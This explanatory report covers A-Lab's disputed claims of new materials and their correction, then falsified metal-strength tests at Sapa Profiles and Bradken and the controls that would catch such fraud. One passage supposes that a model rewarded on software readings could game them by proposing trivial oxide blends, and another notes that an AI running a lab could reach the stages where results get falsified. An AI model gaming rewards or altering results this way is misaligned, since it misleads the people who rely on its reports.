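For some other compounds, X-rays can hardly distinguish order from disorder. X-rays scatter from electrons. A tin atom has 50 electrons and an antimony atom has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues could explain one claimed compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen as a known disordered compound mixed with tin oxide.

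### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave's early criticisms in December 2023 with more data supporting the results. He accepted that a person could fit the patterns better, but wrote that the objective was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

*Nature* corrected the paper in 2026. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the correction upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes, classed four as inconclusive, and limited the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. With 57 targets in the amended paper, the success rate is 63%. Szymanski and colleagues had refitted every pattern by hand. In the 36 upheld cases, the fit was satisfactory only when they included the target. In the other four, the target's pattern was too similar to those of known compounds to tell them apart. Leeman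 and colleagues had examined a different set of 36 compounds, which left out seven partial successes and included two that people had helped to make.

The correction does not fully answer the critics, because the two sides define success differently. The amended paper counts a disordered version of the target as a success. It also acknowledges that for many targets, earlier papers had reported the same or a closely related composition. Leeman and colleagues asked whether A-Lab had made a compound that nobody had made before. The same X-ray pattern therefore makes Mg₃NiO₄ a success by the amended paper's definition but not by theirs. Even by the amended paper's definition, the software had reported four successes that the X-ray evidence could not confirm.

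A-Lab measured real powders but relied on software to interpret the measurements, and a policy rewarded on the software's output could have learned to exploit its mistakes. For example, magnesium and nickel oxides mix in any proportion, so a model rewarded for new compounds could propose Mg₃NiO₄, then Mg₅Ni₃O₈, then Mg₇NiO₈, and earn a reward each time for a slightly different blend of the same two oxides. A-Lab was not trained to seek such rewards, but its results contained something similar. Five of its claimed compounds were variants of lead antimony oxide, and Leeman and colleagues think all five were probably known disordered materials.

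Repeating the X-ray scan would not correct this error. Measuring the composition would not correct it either, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. Leeman and colleagues recommend that a laboratory first try to explain the pattern with known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients, and claim a new compound only if it explains the evidence better.

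A similar mistake occurred with MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating crystals, which proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound. Juelsholt (2025) reports in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered in the compound chemists made. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, repeats A-Lab's original count of 41 new compounds out of 58, so a model trained on published papers could learn the uncorrected claim.

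### Checking the software's readings

Newer projects have added human checks. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), an A-Lab dataset with 1,950 automated fits, researchers confirmed or rejected the fits and redid the rejected ones by hand. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes AI agents that are told both which compounds the software identified and how well each pattern fits. The researchers also inspected every pattern after the experiments.

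Automatic checks catch only some errors. In *AutoXRD* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse X-ray patterns, 46 of 340 runs failed a check on whether the analysis had run properly and was physically possible. Some passing runs still gave the wrong dimensions for the crystal's repeating unit. *AutoXRD* suggests comparing the measured pattern with the peaks expected from each candidate answer and flagging cases where more than one answer fits.

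At ten minutes per fit, an expert would need 325 hours to check 1,950 fits. A laboratory training a model on such results could instead have experts check a random sample and every claimed discovery. It could also add powders whose contents it already knows, including disordered ones, to measure how often the software misidentifies them.

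## Sapa Profiles and Bradken: falsified tests of metal

A-Lab's software misread real measurements by mistake, but employees at two American metal producers, Sapa Profiles and the Bradken foundry, deliberately falsified strength and toughness results for 19 and 32 years, respectively. Both companies ran standard tests on real metal, so the cases are a good check on the idea that nobody can game a physical measurement. The employees' methods show where someone with access can interfere between the metal and the reported number, but not how common such fraud is or whether a trained model would attempt it.

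### Two schemes at Sapa Profiles

Sapa Profiles made aluminium extrusions, long parts formed by pushing metal through a shaped opening, at plants around Portland, Oregon. Its customers included suppliers to NASA and the US Missile Defense Agency. The company certified that its metal met minimum values for yield strength, tensile strength and elongation, and it had to retest or scrap metal that failed.

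Its parent company admitted the main facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), under which prosecutors put a fraud charge on hold for three years. Employees ran two overlapping schemes:

| | Smaller plant, on paper | Main laboratory, on computer |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1996–2006 | 2002–2015 |
| Leader | The plant manager | Dennis Balius, the laboratory supervisor |
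| Altered results | about 2,019 | at least 4,126 |
| Customers affected | more than 200 | about 251 |
| Company's profit on the orders | about $420,000 | about $1.42 million |
| Leader's bonuses in those years | $170,130 | $51,412 |

The two men's bonuses depended partly on a measure of production, so failed tests could cost them money. The company's profit on the affected orders was about $300 per altered result. The count for the main laboratory is too low because some data no longer existed and some of the falsification methods did not involve altering a result.

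At the smaller plant, the manager received the test results on a form and changed failing numbers by hand, for example by turning a 1 into a 7. Sometimes he covered a failing number with correction fluid and wrote a passing one over it. Someone then wrote "OK" beside the result, and an assistant typed the false number onto the customer's certificate. The manager was colour-blind and sometimes made the changes in a different colour ink from the original.

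In spring 2002 the plant made three batches of metal to fill two customers' orders. The first two batches failed, and the plant told one customer about the second failure. It sent four samples from the third batch to an outside laboratory, and all four failed. This time the plant changed an elongation result from 5 to 8 and covered another failing result with correction fluid. The manager then added the other customer's name to the form so that the altered results applied to both orders. Metal from this batch went to the Missile Defense Agency.

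An employee found the altered forms in a filing cabinet and told Balius, who was auditing the plant. Some months later the employee also told the quality manager, who replied that new software would soon make handwritten changes impossible. But Balius had been learning to alter results on the main laboratory's computers since about 2002. He later altered results in the new software too, and wrote instructions for his technicians, which had originally explained how to correct typing errors.

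In July 2014 a technician emailed the main plant's manager to report orders to fake tests and pass metal that had failed. The plant manager asked the quality manager to speak to the technician, and the practice continued.

NASA's inspector general had already demanded records from the company in April 2013. The company first supplied black-and-white scans, which did not clearly show the changes. When investigators asked for the originals in 2014, the company's lawyers noticed the different inks. They interviewed Balius and the main plant's manager, but neither mentioned the alterations made on the computer. The company found those only in the summer of 2015, while it was still investigating the paper forms, and it had dismissed Balius by September.

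Balius pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to three years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Sapa Profiles pleaded guilty to mail fraud in May 2019. Between the plea and a civil settlement, it agreed to pay $46.9 million, about 25 times its profit on the affected orders. The US government had excluded it from federal contracts since September 2015.

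### The loss of two satellites

NASA lost the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and another satellite, Glory, in 2011. Both flew on Taurus XL rockets whose fairings, the shells that protect a satellite on its way through the atmosphere, failed to open. The extra weight of the fairing kept the first satellite from reaching orbit. The fairing had a frangible joint, a metal part that an explosive charge is meant to break.

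The first investigations did not establish why the fairings stayed closed. NASA's board for the 2009 launch listed the joint as one of four possible causes. The board for the 2011 launch had no physical evidence to examine, according to NASA's summary, so it relied on tests of similar hardware, simulations and data sent back during the flights.

In 2019, after several more years of work, NASA named faulty aluminium from Sapa Profiles as the technical root cause of both failures and put the loss at more than $700 million. Sapa Profiles disputes this. The Department of Justice stated that the claims in the civil settlement are only allegations, except for the facts the companies admitted, and that nobody has determined liability.

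The admitted facts do not mention the launch failures. They do describe a March 2007 order whose certificate showed passing results, although the metal failed when tested for NASA's investigation. Nobody could recover the original test data, so it is not known whether Balius's laboratory altered that order's results.

The companies' admissions establish that Sapa Profiles falsified thousands of test results, including some for metal used in frangible joints, but not that substandard metal caused the two failures. NASA's explanation is physically plausible because these joints are meant to break, and softer metal can bend where a harder alloy would crack. Whether the explanation is correct depends on how the joint behaved in flight as well as on whether a certificate was false.

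### Bradken's submarine castings

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings for the hulls of US Navy submarines. The Navy set minimum values for strength and toughness so that the steel would survive events such as a collision. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that these batches made up about half of the castings Bradken produced for the Navy and that 30 submarines were affected.

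Thomas may have had no financial motive. The judge called it a crime of "pride and ego", committed by someone who thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. Thomas told investigators she had changed some results because she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at −73 °C, according to an Associated Press report in The Day.

Submarines never operate in seawater that cold, but the requirement may still be sensible. A thick casting with a sharp crack can become brittle at a higher temperature than a small notched bar of the same steel, so testing the bar in severe cold leaves a margin of safety. Even if the test had been a poor proxy for performance at sea, the Navy could not compensate for castings that had failed it without knowing which ones they were.

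The foundry avoided the cost of remaking castings that failed. Court filings contain no evidence that its managers knew of the fraud before May 2017, when a laboratory employee found altered test cards. The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Pleads Guilty to Faking Tests on U.S. Nuclear Sub Steel* identifies this employee as a new laboratory manager. Bradken reported the findings to the Navy but then suggested that the discrepancies were not the result of fraud. In the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company admits that these misleading statements hindered the Navy's investigation.

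Thomas pleaded guilty in November 2021 and received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Bradken accepted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $10.9 million. The civil case was narrower than the criminal one. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* covers at least 50 batches from 2009 to 2017, and in it Bradken admits no liability beyond what it had admitted in the criminal case.

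Johnson reports in *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs* that no one alleged any submarine parts had failed. But by the sentencing, the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, to find out which parts were substandard and how much risk they posed. It still has to monitor some of the parts.

### Where the false results entered

Someone can falsify a test result when preparing the specimen, running the machine or recording the number, and Balius's laboratory interfered at all three stages. The descriptions of the first two groups of methods below draw partly on the Department of Justice's *Information* (2017), the document that charged him.

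| Stage | What employees did |
|---|---|
| Specimen | Cut bars to sizes outside the standard; tested metal from a different batch that was more likely to pass |
| Test | Ran the machine too fast; accepted one passing retest when the standard required two |
| Record | Changed failing numbers; entered results for tests that nobody had run; used one customer's result for another |

At Bradken, the known alterations were to the records. An AI model that only proposes alloy compositions would have no access to these stages, but a system that also ran the laboratory might have access to all of them.

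### Controlling the specimen

A technician can accurately measure a specimen cut from the wrong metal. To prevent this, someone who does not work for the production department can choose where to cut each specimen and stamp it with a code number. A technician who doesn't know which order the specimen belongs to or what minimum it must reach will find it much harder to tell which results need changing. The cost is mainly staff time, which would add $15 to each test if the work took 15 minutes per specimen at $60 an hour.

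The laboratory can also keep the broken halves of each bar and an untested piece of the same metal. The halves would show whether the bar had the right dimensions, and another laboratory could test the spare piece years later. An aluminium piece 20 cm long and 2 cm square weighs about 216 grams, so 10,000 of them would weigh just over two tonnes and fill less than a cubic metre. But if the producer chooses the spare piece, it can take that piece from a better batch too.

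### Controlling the test

Balius's technicians ran the machine too fast to test more samples and ship more orders. They slowed it down before audits and customer visits, so an inspector who announced a visit would have seen a correct test. If a machine stored force, extension and time throughout every test, an inspector could calculate the speed afterwards. At 100 readings a second, a 40-second test produces about 100 kilobytes of data, so storing 100,000 tests would cost very little.

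Such records would also show how many specimens the laboratory had tested. Under the standard, a batch whose first specimen fails can still pass if two more specimens both pass. Suppose each specimen from a poor batch has a 30% chance of passing, independently of the others. With two retests, the batch passes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3² = 36% of the time.

With only one retest, it passes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of the time.

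So skipping the second retest lets through many more poor batches, even if every reading is accurate.

A customer can test the whole process by secretly submitting metal that it knows is below the minimum strength, labelled like any other sample. If the laboratory falsifies every failing result, a single sample will expose it. If it falsifies only one in five, the customer needs 14 samples for a 96% chance of catching at least one falsified result. The samples must look like ordinary production, and the customer must first have their strength accurately measured elsewhere.

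### Controlling the record

Automatic recording removes the need for a person to copy numbers. Hydro (2019), which bought Sapa in 2017, reports spending more than $14 million on automated tensile testing across its North American operations, an average of about $600,000 for each of its 23 manufacturing sites there.

Automation is not enough by itself. Sapa Profiles replaced its handwritten forms with software in 2006, but laboratory staff could still edit the numbers. The paper forms had at least kept the different inks as evidence. A safer system would keep the original reading permanently, record who made each correction, and require approval from someone outside the laboratory. Whoever administers the system could still misuse it, so a copy of the readings should go to the customer or another outside body as soon as the test ends.

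Using an outside laboratory didn't prevent fraud in 2002 either, because it sent its report back to the plant that had made the metal. If the laboratory had also sent the report to the customers, they would have seen four failures. Sending the customer a copy costs almost nothing once the customer has paid for the test.

Someone also has to act when employees report false results. Employees at both companies noticed them, but those at Sapa Profiles reported them to people who were involved in the falsification or did not stop it. Sapa Profiles later strengthened its compliance hotline and dismissed an employee who had failed to investigate a complaint properly. Bradken created new positions to oversee laboratory testing and installed a record system with controls against fraud.

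### Retesting a random sample

NASA says it cannot retest every component, but retesting a few can reveal falsified results. Suppose half of a supplier's batches have false results, as at Bradken, and all of these batches would fail an honest test. A customer that retests five batches at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one false result. At the Measurlabs prices given earlier, five tensile tests would cost €822, excluding the cost of obtaining the metal. Impact tests in severe cold would be priced differently, but would probably still cost a tiny fraction of the Navy's $14 million.

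Some bad batches might be only slightly below the minimum and pass when retested. If half of the bad batches passed, the customer would have a 76% chance of detecting the problem with five retests and a 96% chance with 11. If fraud were rarer, with only 2% of batches bad, and every bad batch failed its retest, the customer would need 149 retests for a 95% chance of detecting it, at a cost of about €21,700.

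Different bars from the same batch can give different results, so a failed retest does not prove fraud. An investigator needs the original test data to find out whether someone changed the reported result, and NASA lacked that data for the March 2007 order.
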